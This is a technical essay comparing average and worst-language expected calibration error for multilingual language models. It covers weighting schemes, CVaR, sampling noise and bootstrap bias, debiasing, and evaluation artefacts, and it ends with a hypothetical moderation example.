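In the worst case, pooling languages can hide all of the calibration error. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally common groups, treated here as two languages. A classifier always has a confidence of 70%, but it is right 90% of the time in Finnish and 50% of the time in Malay. Over both languages it is right 70% of the time, so its pooled ECE is 0, although it is 20 points underconfident in Finnish and 20 points overconfident in Malay.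 The average and the maximum of the two per-language errors are both 20 points.

The pooled figure also changes with the traffic, even though the classifier does not:

| Share of inputs in Malay | Overall accuracy | Pooled ECE | Traffic-weighted average ECE | Worst-language ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 25% | 80% | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 70% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 60% | 10 | 20 | 20 |
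| 100% | 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Xiong and colleagues prove the first inequality for any way of splitting the examples at each confidence level. Pooled and average error are equal only if every group errs in the same direction within each bin, so that no errors cancel. Pooling would probably hide little of Aya's error, since Aya was overconfident in every language. LLaMA3's errors could cancel more, since they ran in both directions even within Bengali.

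### A ceiling for an unknown mix of languages

A deployer can reach the ceiling as well as stay under it. If all the traffic comes from the worst language, the pooled ECE is that language's ECE. The worst-language ECE is therefore exactly the largest pooled ECE that any mix of the tested languages can produce:

$$\max_{w}\ \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}}(w) = \max_l \mathrm{ECE}(l)$$

In the ten-language example, Model B's pooled ECE will be at most 7 for any mix of the languages. Model A has an ECE of 2 in nine languages and 42 in the tenth, so its pooled ECE is only guaranteed to be at most 42. If half the traffic were in the tenth language, Model A's pooled ECE could be as high as 22, even though its equally weighted average is 6.

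*Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages* (Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2021) applies three criteria from decision theory to a model's training loss when the mix of languages is uncertain. The Bayes criterion minimises the average loss over an assumed distribution of languages. The minimax criterion minimises the maximum loss across languages, which the paper describes as a game in which the scientist picks a model and nature then picks the language where it does worst. The Neyman–Pearson criterion minimises the average while keeping each language's loss below a fixed limit. For calibration, limiting every language's ECE to 10 points is the same as limiting the worst-language ECE to 10 points.

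Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, make a similar argument about accuracy. A developer may choose sensible weights for the languages at release, but the balance between languages can change afterwards. They show that choosing the model with the highest minimum accuracy amounts to preparing for the least favourable weights. Those weights may be very unlikely to occur, so this result doesn't settle whether a developer should prepare for them.

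The guarantee rests on two conditions, and neither is safe to assume. (It also treats each measured ECE as exact, when it is an estimate from a finite test set.)

One condition is that the model's calibration within each language stays the same. But a language's ECE pools dialects, topics and kinds of writer, and errors can cancel among these as they did between Finnish and Malay. Suppose the 90% and 50% accuracies belonged to two dialects of one language. Its ECE would be 0 while both dialects were equally common, but 20 if the speakers of either one stopped using the product, even with the mix of languages unchanged.

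Differences of this kind do occur within a language. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) reports that question answering worked about 10% less well for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for those in Kenya. This difference in performance need not mean a difference in calibration. Xiong and colleagues provide closer evidence from 504 image classifiers, comparing accuracy on typical and unusual images at matched levels of confidence. Accuracy differed significantly in over 80% of the models (72% after correcting for the number of tests) and was usually lower on the unusual images. If text classifiers behave in the same way, a shift towards unusual inputs could raise a language's ECE above its measured value.

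The other condition is that every language the model encounters in use has been tested, which is hard to meet because existing tests cover few languages. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets. Together these cover 219 of the world's more than 6,500 languages. Between a fifth and just over a third of the 219 appear in only one dataset (the paper's count and its percentage disagree). The ten best-resourced languages typically have tests for 14 kinds of task, but the 160 or so low-resource languages have tests for one to three, mostly translation and simple classification. The safety and toxicity tests that the developer of a hate-speech classifier would need are even scarcer. Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 pairings of a dataset with a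 language that tested either, nearly all of them in better-resourced languages.

The tested languages are also not a random sample from which one could estimate the rest. Ponti and colleagues found that Universal Dependencies, then the most comprehensive collection of hand-annotated text in many languages, covered 18 of the world's 245 language families. The maximum error over tested languages guarantees nothing about a language from one of the other 227 families.

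### What the average depends on

The traffic-weighted average is the expected ECE for the language of a randomly chosen input. It is also an upper bound on the pooled ECE for that traffic.

The average also limits the maximum, but only loosely. If ten equally weighted languages have an average ECE of 6, their ECEs add up to 60, so no language can exceed 60. With more languages, the limit soon becomes useless. For mBERT on XNLI, the average over 14 languages was 12.34, which gives a limit of about 173. ECE cannot exceed 100, so the average alone did not rule out any value for Thai.

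Two models can have nearly the same average accuracy but very different accuracy on their worst languages. Choudhury and Deshpande discuss a published comparison in which models label words as nouns, verbs and so on. XLM-R averaged 72.6 over the test languages, and MMTE, a model taken from a translation system, averaged 72.3. On its lowest-scoring language, XLM-R scored 15.9, while MMTE's lowest score was 43.1.

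Then there is the choice of weights. Blasi and colleagues put the main options into one formula. If language $l$ has $n_l$ speakers, its weight is

$$w_l = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{k} n_k^{\tau}}$$

Setting $\tau = 1$ weights each language in proportion to its number of speakers, while $\tau = 0$ weights all languages equally. Values in between are compromises, so at $\tau = 0.5$ a language with a hundred times as many speakers as another gets ten times the weight.

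They used the weights to combine measures of how well language technology performs, but the same formula works for calibration error. The next table applies it to Model A, assuming that each of the nine well-calibrated languages has 100 million speakers.

| Speakers of the tenth language | Equal weights ($\tau = 0$) | Compromise ($\tau = 0.5$) | By speakers ($\tau = 1$) | Worst-language ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
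| 4 million | 6.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 42 |
| 400 million | 6.0 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 42 |

Model B's average is 7 in every cell. If the tenth language is small, Model A has the lower average whichever weights the evaluator picks. If that language is large, which model has the lower average depends on the weights.

The weights also affect which languages look most worth improving. Blasi and colleagues found that weighting by number of speakers favours work on Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, while close to equal weights favour very small languages such as North Sami and Warlpiri. Weights between these extremes favour languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba.

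Speaker numbers are a poor substitute for traffic when the two differ, as they will if a product is popular in some countries and absent from others. A company that already has users can count its inputs by language and use those shares as weights. Before release it has to guess, and an equally weighted average assumes that it will receive the same number of inputs in every language.

Weighting languages equally also favours the language families with the most languages in the benchmark. In *Average Is Not Enough*, Pikuliak and Šimko (2023) re-examined a published comparison of methods for finding names in text in 41 languages, 55% of which were Germanic, Italic or Slavic. A method that transferred knowledge from other languages had an average score of 64.5, compared with 62.1 for training on a small amount of data in the target language alone. But the transfer method was better only within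 a cluster of mostly related European languages, and it was worse for every non-European language. They say they chose this comparison because its bias was so obvious, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Adding or dropping languages

Testing more languages can raise the maximum but cannot lower it, while the average can rise or fall. If the developers of Model A tested ten further languages and found an ECE of 2 in each, the average would fall from 6 to 4 and the maximum would stay at 42. If they dropped the tenth language from the evaluation, the maximum would fall to 2 without any change to the model.

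A developer who tests many languages tends to report a higher maximum calibration error than one who tests only a few well-resourced languages, and maxima over different sets of languages are not comparable. The choice of languages can even change which of two models has the lower maximum. In Zhou and colleagues' results on the exam questions, Aya has a lower maximum than LLaMA3 over all fifteen languages. Over the six European languages (English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish), LLaMA3 has the lower maximum, 25.8 against 28.2 for Aya.

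A fair comparison of two evaluations uses only the languages they share, with the same task and the same bins. Any published maximum should therefore appear with the list of languages evaluated.

### Measures between the average and the maximum

An evaluator who finds the average too forgiving and the maximum too dependent on one language has several options in between.

The simplest option is a high quantile, such as the 90th percentile, which is the lowest value that at least 90% of the languages do not exceed. For Model A that is 2, because nine of the ten languages have an ECE of 2, so this measure misses the bad language. Some software interpolates between neighbouring values and would return 6 instead. With so few languages, a quantile depends heavily on how it is computed.

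The mean of the worst fifth is the average of the two highest of the ten values, which is (42 + 2) / 2 = 22 for Model A. Statisticians call a mean over the worst part of a distribution the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Several works treat CVaR as a measure of fairness. One of them, *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), credits Williamson and Menon with the idea of interpreting it as the worst average loss for any subgroup of a given size.

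It also comes with a guarantee of its own. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, define CVaR over subgroups as the highest weighted average that an adversary could produce by changing the weights, within a limit:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{w}\ \sum_l w_l\,\mathrm{ECE}(l) \quad \text{where } w_l \le \frac{\pi_l}{\alpha} \text{ for every } l$$

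Their definition works for any loss, and here the loss is ECE. $\pi_l$ is the language's share in some reference mix, and $\alpha$ is the size of the worst part, so $\alpha = 0.2$ for the worst fifth. No language may then exceed five times its reference share. With ten equal languages, the reference share is 10% and the limit is 50%. Model A's weighted average is highest when half the traffic is in the tenth language, which gives 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 2 = 22, the same number as before. Because pooled ECE is at most the weighted average, Model A's pooled ECE cannot exceed 22 in any mix where no language has more than half the traffic.

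CVaR is the ordinary average at $\alpha = 1$, where the weights are fixed, and the maximum at $\alpha = 0.1$, where a single language may take all the traffic. A deployer with a rough estimate of the traffic can therefore choose $\alpha$ to match how wrong that estimate might be.

CVaR may also take fewer examples to test than the largest gap over all groups. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) studied how many randomly drawn examples an auditor needs to detect that a model treats some groups differently from the average. For the largest gap, the number grows in proportion to the number of groups. For CVaR, it grows at most with the square root, so going from 15 groups to 60 would at most double the number of examples needed, rather than quadruple it. CVaR needs fewer examples because the test is allowed to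 miss a problem confined to a small share of the groups. Their result applies to detecting a gap, which takes less data than measuring its size, and they derived it for error rates and similar measures, not for binned ECE.

Power means are a third option:

$$M_p = \Bigl(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} \mathrm{ECE}(l)^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

$L$ is the number of languages. At $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the average. As $p$ increases, the largest errors count for more and $M_p$ approaches the maximum. Power means use every language's result and change smoothly, but a value such as 13.4 has no plain interpretation, unlike a value for the worst fifth of languages.

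| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 2 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 7 |
| Power mean, $p = 2$ | 13.4 | 7 |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 22 | 7 |
| Power mean, $p = 4$ | 23.6 | 7 |
| Power mean, $p = 10$ | 33.4 | 7 |
| Worst-language ECE | 42 | 7 |

With real results the differences are smaller. These figures follow from the per-language ECEs that Zhou and colleagues published for the fifteen languages of the exam questions:

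| Summary | LLaMA3 | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 22.2 | 26.4 |
| 80th percentile | 28.4 | 30.1 |
| Mean of the worst fifth (three languages) | 35.3 | 31.4 |
| Worst-language ECE | 41.9 | 32.1 |

LLaMA3 is ahead on the first two measures and Aya on the last two. Much of this is again due to Chinese. Without Chinese, the mean of LLaMA3's three worst languages drops to 30.8, slightly below Aya's 31.4. Averaging over the worst few languages reduces the effect of one odd result but doesn't remove it.

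### What neither number guarantees

A low ECE in every language does not make the most confident answers reliable. ECE averages over all of a language's examples, and software often acts on only a few of them. If it acts on a share $s$ of the examples in language $l$, those above some confidence threshold at the edge of a bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy among them can be as large as

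$$\frac{\mathrm{ECE}(l)}{s}$$

Suppose a moderation team lets software delete the 5% of comments on which the classifier is most confident, with an average confidence of 97%. If the ECE is 2 points, confidence on those comments could exceed accuracy by 2 / 0.05 = 40 points, and then only 57% of the deletions would be right. This could happen in every language even with a worst-language ECE of 2 points, which would look excellent.

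*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the largest gap between the score and the true frequency at any score value in either of two groups. Under the paper's method for turning scores into yes-or-no decisions, the share of "yes" decisions that are right differs between the groups by at most twice that gap. If the gap is at most 5 points, for example, the difference is at most 10 points. This guarantee requires measuring the gap at every score value in every group, including values that few examples have.

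Low calibration error also doesn't make a classifier useful. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) say that accuracy makes predictions useful and calibration makes them trustworthy, though they warn that "trustworthy" means more than any formula can capture. A model that picked at random among four equally likely options, always with 25% confidence, would have a true ECE of 0 in every language, so its average and maximum would both be 0.

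LLaMA3 came close to this in Yoruba, with a low ECE of 8.2 and an accuracy of 27.4%. Zhou and colleagues also report how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For LLaMA3 this was 80% in English and 58% in Yoruba, compared with 50% by chance. The confidence scores would give a Yoruba speaker a fairly accurate indication that the model is usually wrong, but little help in finding the right answers. A developer who judged LLaMA3 by its ECEs alone might overlook Yoruba and work on German, where the ECE is 25.8 but the model is right 44% of the time.

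## How much of a high maximum is noise or artefact?

With 400 test examples per language, sampling noise alone can produce a worst-language ECE of 7 to 9 points, even if the model is perfectly calibrated in every language. Noise explains little of the published maxima of 20 points or more. But several of the highest values come from languages in which the model did no better than guessing, and some of these values seem to result from faults in the evaluation.

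### Why a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 40 answers with a confidence of 75%. On average 30 of them will be right, but one test set might have 27 right answers and another 33. Both results count as a gap of 7.5 points. Over many test sets the positive and negative gaps would cancel, but ECE takes their absolute values, so random error increases it.

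The ECE that remains under perfect calibration is the noise floor. In a bin of $k$ examples with true accuracy $p$, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. If the errors are roughly normal, their average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times that. With $n$ examples spread equally over $B$ bins, $k$ is $n/B$ and every bin has the same expected gap, so

$$\text{noise floor} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

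Ahuja and colleagues measured an average accuracy of about 75% for XLM-R outside English on XCOPA and XNLI. Suppose each language's test examples are split evenly into ten bins, each with 75% accuracy. With XCOPA's 400 examples per language, each bin holds 40, so the standard deviation of a bin's accuracy is 6.8 points and the floor is 5.5. With XNLI's 2,500, each bin holds 250, and the standard deviation falls to 2.7 points and the floor to 2.2.

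The floor is lower when the bins fill unevenly. XCOPA questions have two possible answers, so confidence is at least 50% and only five of the ten equal-width bins can contain examples. If those five bins are equally full, the floor is 3.9 points. If one held 60% of the examples and the others 10% each, the floor would be 3.5. An evaluator can estimate the floor for any test set by keeping each example's confidence, marking its answer right with that probability, computing the ECE, and repeating the simulation a few thousand times.

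Subtracting the floor from every result would be a mistake, because noise adds less when the true error is large. In a bin whose true gap is 20 points, random error almost never reverses the direction of the gap, so the random errors cancel over repeated tests. The next table shows the expected ECE for ten equal bins with 75% accuracy.

| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE, 400 examples | Expected ECE, 2,500 examples |
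|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Low values are therefore the least trustworthy. LLaMA3's ECE of 4.0 in English on Belebele comes from 400 questions with an accuracy of 87.8%. With that sample size and accuracy, the floor could be as high as 4.1, so the result is compatible with perfect calibration.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied the bias by simulating models with known calibration error and confidences modelled on those of real image classifiers. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. They also found that, at a 5% false-alarm rate, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable with fewer than 500 examples, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000. They used a version of ECE that squares the gaps, so the thresholds for ordinary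 ECE may differ somewhat. Still, a test set of 400 examples per language is too small to show that a language's error is below, say, 3 points.

### How the number of bins changes the result

Using more bins leaves fewer examples in each, which raises the noise floor, but using fewer can hide error because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel inside a wide bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error, and constructs a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 49 points. In an experiment with 25,000 test images, 15 bins gave an error of about 2 points, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

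Multilingual test sets are much smaller, so noise matters more. Zhou and colleagues recomputed their results on the exam questions, with 1,000 questions per language, for five numbers of bins:

| Bins | LLaMA3, English | LLaMA3, other languages | Aya, English | Aya, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 25.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| 15 | 5.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
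| 20 | 5.6 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 28.3 |
| 25 | 6.1 | 23.1 | 21.3 | 28.3 |

LLaMA3's English ECE nearly doubles between 5 and 25 bins. With equally filled bins and LLaMA3's accuracy of 61%, the noise floor would rise from 2.7 to 6.1 points over the same range, so most of the English ECE could be noise. The other three columns are far above the floor and change little beyond ten bins. LLaMA3's average ECE outside English is 5.6 times its English ECE with 5 bins but 3.8 times with 25. Ratios to a small English error are therefore unreliable, and differences in points are safer.

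Bias also depends on how the evaluator places the bins. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of examples than with bins of equal width. Their classifiers were often close to 100% confident, so equal-width bins put most examples in the top bin and left the others nearly empty.

### The largest of many noisy estimates

Taking the highest of several estimates adds a second upward bias. Even if every language had the same true error, the estimates would differ by chance, and the maximum would be the one that chance had raised the most.

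In the case with 400 examples and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model's ECE has a mean of 5.5 points and a standard deviation of about 1.3. (The absolute gap in one bin has a standard deviation of 0.60 × 6.8 = 4.1 points, and averaging ten bins divides this by $\sqrt{10}$.) The highest of nine independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.49 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 120 is about 2.57 above.

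| Languages tested | Expected maximum, 400 examples each | Expected maximum, 2,500 examples each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 120 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

None of these languages has a real calibration problem. The figures assume that errors are independent and roughly normal. The true distribution has a slightly longer upper tail, which raises the maximum across 120 languages by a few tenths of a point, while positively correlated errors across languages would lower it.

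Thai's ECE of 45 on XNLI is not noise, since the expected maximum for a calibrated model is about 3. The XCOPA results are less clear. Suppose XLM-R had a true ECE of 20 points in all nine languages and was always overconfident. Its measured ECE would vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the highest of the nine would be about 23.2. The actual maximum was 29.3 and the average 20.1, so chance could explain about a third of the difference. For mBERT, whose accuracy was lower, chance could explain 3.7 points of a 5.5-point difference. The mBERT result alone would be weak evidence that Swahili was worse than the other languages, but Swahili was also the worst language for XLM-R.

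The same bias affects other ways of summarising differences between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six, including the gap between the best and worst group and the largest distance from the average. They found that all six exaggerate the differences, most of all when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

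$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}$$

Subtracting the last term removes the bias if each group's estimate is unbiased. ECE roughly meets that condition when it is well above the noise floor. LLaMA3's ECEs in the 14 non-English languages of the exam questions have a variance of about 83 squared points. With 1,000 questions per language, noise contributes only two or three squared points, so nearly all of the variance reflects real differences between languages. By contrast, in an income dataset that Lum and colleagues analysed, differences between groups that had appeared significant were no longer so after the correction.

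Even when the spread is real, it may be uncertain which language is worst. Aya's highest ECEs were 32.07 in Korean and 32.01 in Swahili, each with a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so a new sample of questions could easily reverse their order.

### Confidence intervals

Evaluators usually use the bootstrap to compute an interval around an ECE. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recompute the ECE, and do this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

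A simple bootstrap interval for ECE tends to sit too high, because the original test set already contains random error and each resample adds more. Zhou and colleagues drew 2,000 resamples for each model, and many of their intervals show this problem. LLaMA3's English ECE was 4.6, near the bottom of its interval of 3.9 to 8.8. Aya's average ECE outside English was 26.77, and its interval was 26.74 to 29.06. Lum and colleagues found the same problem with measures of differences between groups, where simple bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than they should. Their corrected variance estimator therefore subtracts the noise twice, once for the original sample and once for the resampling.

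When resampling a translated benchmark, an evaluator should also draw each question together with all its translations, because a question that is hard or badly written in English is often hard in Swahili too. Zhou and colleagues resampled each language separately, which treats the languages as independent.

Testing languages on the same questions can make their errors correlated. If the errors of 14 languages have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 2.7 times what it would be if they were independent. The standard error of the difference between two languages is about 30% smaller, because shared difficulties cancel. Intervals that ignore the shared questions are therefore too narrow for averages and too wide for comparisons between languages. LLaMA3's gap of 18.5 points between English and the other languages is too large for this to matter, but Qwen2.5's gap of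 5.5 points is less certain.

For a maximum, the intervals also have to hold for all languages at once. Suppose each language's ECE has a standard error of 2.2 points, as in the XCOPA example. An ordinary 95% interval extends 4.2 points either way. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the languages, so the interval extends 6.0 points either way for nine languages and 7.6 for 120. With at least 95% probability, the true maximum lies between the highest lower limit and the highest upper limit. For XLM-R on XCOPA, that range is roughly 23 to 35 points, which is entirely above the average of 20.1.

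None of these intervals covers differences between training runs. Fine-tuning the same model again with a different random seed could change the ECEs even on the same questions.

### Debiasing and partial pooling

Random error is easier to remove from squared gaps than from absolute ones. The debiased estimator in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, which comes from weather forecasting, subtracts each bin's estimated noise from its squared gap:

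$$\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

In the bin of 40 answers with a confidence of 75%, if 33 are right, the squared gap is 56 squared points, and subtracting the correction of 37 leaves 19. If exactly 30 are right, the squared gap is 0 and subtracting the correction gives −48. For a calibrated model, these positive and negative results cancel over many bins and test sets. With the correction, the number of examples needed for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins, so four times as many bins need about twice as many examples, instead of about four times as many without it.

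Ordinary ECE has no equally clean correction because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* offers only a heuristic one. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) notes that unbiased estimates are impossible in general, and instead smooths the corner to construct confidence intervals. Better methods exist for squared gaps. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses a debiased estimator to build intervals that are valid in simulations and detect miscalibration more often than resampling does. *T-Cal* (2022), a statistical test for miscalibration, gives an example in which the uncorrected squared error is lower on average for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one. A test based on the uncorrected error would fail in this case, but the debiased version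 works.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a method that keeps adding bins while accuracy rises from each bin to the next. In their simulations, it had less bias than the debiased estimator for realistic, somewhat miscalibrated models, but more for perfectly calibrated ones. They also compared three recalibration methods on ten image classifiers. Choosing by the standard ECE identified the best method for three classifiers, and choosing by their method identified it for seven.

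Debiasing each language does not debias the maximum. Nine unbiased estimates still have a highest value that is, on average, too high. Partial pooling deals with this by moving each language's estimate towards the average of all languages, and moving it further when the estimate is noisier. If true errors differ between languages with a standard deviation $\tau$, and a language's estimate has standard error $s$, the language keeps a share

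$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

of its distance from the average. Suppose the average is 10 points, $\tau$ is 4 and a language measures 18. With a standard error of 2.2 points it keeps 77% of the distance and its estimate becomes 16.1. With a standard error of 5 points, typical of 100 examples, it keeps 39% and becomes 13.1.

*Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) applies a related idea to estimates with an unknown bias. Debiasing each estimate separately gives wide intervals, so the method uses many tasks to estimate how large the biases usually are, then partly undoes the correction, which shortens the intervals.

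Pooling works well if the languages resemble one another, but it can hide a real outlier. If XNLI had contained only 100 Thai examples, the same calculation would have lowered mBERT's estimate from 45 points to about 24. With its actual 2,500 examples, the estimate would have stayed above 40. A developer looking for the worst language should therefore also publish the unpooled estimates.

### Weighting each group by its noise

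*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) keeps the maximum but divides each group's error by its expected noise. Its metric uses the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. The metric is defined for the predicted probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and it works the same way for confidence and correctness. When every example counts equally, the calculation for group $k$ with $n_k$ examples is as follows.

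1. Sort the group's examples by confidence. Let $S_i$ be the confidence of example $i$, and let $R_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Keep a running total of the differences, starting from $C_0 = 0$: $C_j = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{j}(R_i - S_i)$.
3. Subtract the lowest value of the running total from the highest: $D_k = \max_j C_j - \min_j C_j$. This is the largest total mismatch over any unbroken range of confidence.
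4. Compute the noise expected from a calibrated model: $\sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sqrt{\sum_i S_i(1-S_i)}$.

The metric is the largest weighted error, where group 0 is the whole test set:

$$M = \max_k \; D_k\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples, all with a confidence near 75%. Then $\sigma_0$ is 0.43 points. A language with 400 of these examples has a $\sigma_k$ of 2.2 points, so its error is multiplied by one fifth. An error of 20 points in that language becomes a weighted error of 4 points. A calibrated model would have an average $D_k$ of about 3.5 points there, or 0.7 points after weighting.

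Guy and colleagues tested what happens without the weights. In one experiment, they used a survey of about 134,000 Californian households to predict whether a household had a tablet computer. They randomly defined 1,000 groups by household characteristics, some with as few as ten members, and measured the errors in percentage points before and after recalibrating the model.

| Measure | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
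|---|---|---|
| Error over the whole test set, $D_0$ | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| Weighted maximum, $M$ | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Unweighted maximum of $D_k$ | 40.7 | 53.5 |
| Error expected by chance in the group with that maximum | 20.4 | 18.6 |

The unweighted maximum rose even though calibration improved greatly overall. This maximum came from tiny groups, where chance alone would produce an error of about 20 points. The largest of 1,000 such errors would be higher still. In 72 further comparisons, the unweighted maximum was seldom more than a few times the error expected by chance.

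The drawback is that the weights reduce the influence of small groups even when their errors are real. In the example above, an error of 20 points in the 400-example language counts for less than an error of 5 points over the whole test set. Guy and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the metric reflects smaller groups more as overall calibration improves. The weights also depend on the number of test examples in a language, not the number of speakers. If a benchmark has the same number of examples in each language, the weights hardly change the order of the languages.

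The weighting follows Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao. *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* proves guarantees in which a group's permitted error, measured over the whole population, scales with the square root of the group's size. If the tolerance for the whole population is 1 point, a group that makes up 1% of the population is allowed an error of 10 points within the group. Earlier guarantees allowed every group the same error measured over the whole population, which for that group would be 100 points within the group, or no protection. The square-root rule therefore protects small groups better than those guarantees, but it is much less strict than requiring the same ECE in every language.

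### When the highest value is an artefact

Larger samples and better statistics cannot fix a faulty evaluation. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting the below-chance results, which include LLaMA3's ECE of 41.9 in Chinese, where its accuracy was 23.1%. They note that the model's Brier score in Chinese was among its best outside English, because the score rewards low confidence when most answers are wrong.

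The published Chinese figures also conflict with each other. LLaMA3's average confidence was 22.2% when it was right and 23.6% when it was wrong. A right answer therefore missed by 77.8 points on average and a wrong one by 23.6. Weighted by accuracy, the average miss is

$$0.231 \times 77.8 + 0.769 \times 23.6 \approx 36.1$$

ECE cannot exceed this, because grouping examples into bins can only cancel errors. An ECE of 41.9 therefore cannot come from the same predictions, and it is unclear which figure is wrong.

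The confidence values suggest a problem with the answer format. Zhou and colleagues define confidence as the highest of four probabilities that add up to 1, so it should never be below 25%. Yet LLaMA3's average confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. Some of the probability must have gone to outputs other than the four option letters. LLaMA3's results on Belebele show that it can read Chinese, which supports this explanation.

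Other maxima are even more suspicious. Of the six model families with per-language results on the exam questions, five had their highest ECE in a language where accuracy was below chance:

| Model | Language with the highest ECE | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Bengali | 0.1 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek | Korean | 1.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | Yoruba | 2.0 | 47.0 |
| Phi | Japanese | 8.3 | 46.7 |
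| LLaMA3 | Chinese | 23.1 | 41.9 |
| Aya | Korean | 45.0 | 32.1 |

Mistral got one of 1,000 questions right in Bengali, while guessing would get about 250 right. A model that rarely outputs any of the four answer letters could easily score that low, but ignorance of Bengali cannot explain the score.

The evaluator should first check how often the model's top output is a valid option, and how much total probability the valid options receive. Reading a few dozen raw outputs will often reveal the cause, such as a letter in another script, a full-width character or an answer that starts with a word. The evaluator can then try another prompt or scoring method, though the new method may also have problems. When Zhou and colleagues let LLaMA3 write its answer and extracted the letter, its accuracy on a smaller set of questions was 40.5% in English and 27.0% in the other languages.

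Comparing models helps show whether a high error comes from the test or the model. Aya, Qwen2.5, Phi and DeepSeek answered between 43% and 52% of the Chinese exam questions correctly, so mistranslation or a wrong answer key cannot be the main reason for LLaMA3's failure. If every model had failed, the translations and labels would be the first things to check. Even when most models do well, a bilingual reviewer should check a sample of the questions, because Yeom and colleagues found defects in Chinese and Hindi questions.

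If the fault is in the evaluation script, the evaluator should fix it and rerun the test. If the released product would use the same prompt and extraction method, its users would encounter the same failure. That would be a real problem of accuracy or output format, and recalibrating the model would not solve it.

Dropping languages in which a model scores at chance level, without saying so, can make the model look better calibrated than it is. The cut-off of 25% is also too low, because with 1,000 questions, two standard errors above chance is 27.7%. Raising the cut-off to that level leaves the maxima of LLaMA3, Aya and Qwen2.5 unchanged and lowers those of Mistral and Phi by less than 2 points. DeepSeek's maximum drops from 32.7 to 18.5, by far the lowest of the six, because only eight of its fifteen languages remain. A maximum that leaves out languages at chance level should appear next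 to a list of those languages, with the accuracy and the share of valid answers in each.

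## When should the worst language outweigh the average?

The worst language should count for more than the average when mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and when improving that language does little harm to the others. Otherwise the average is usually the better guide, because it includes everyone the model affects.

A hypothetical platform deletes a post whenever its classifier is at least 90% confident that the post is hateful. It deletes 100,000 posts a month, with an average confidence of 95% in every language. In most languages, 90% of the deletions are correct, but in one language, which accounts for 1% of deletions, 45% are correct.

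| | Deletions | Wrongful deletions | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one language | 1,000 | 550 | 45% |
| All other languages | 99,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,450 | 89.6% |

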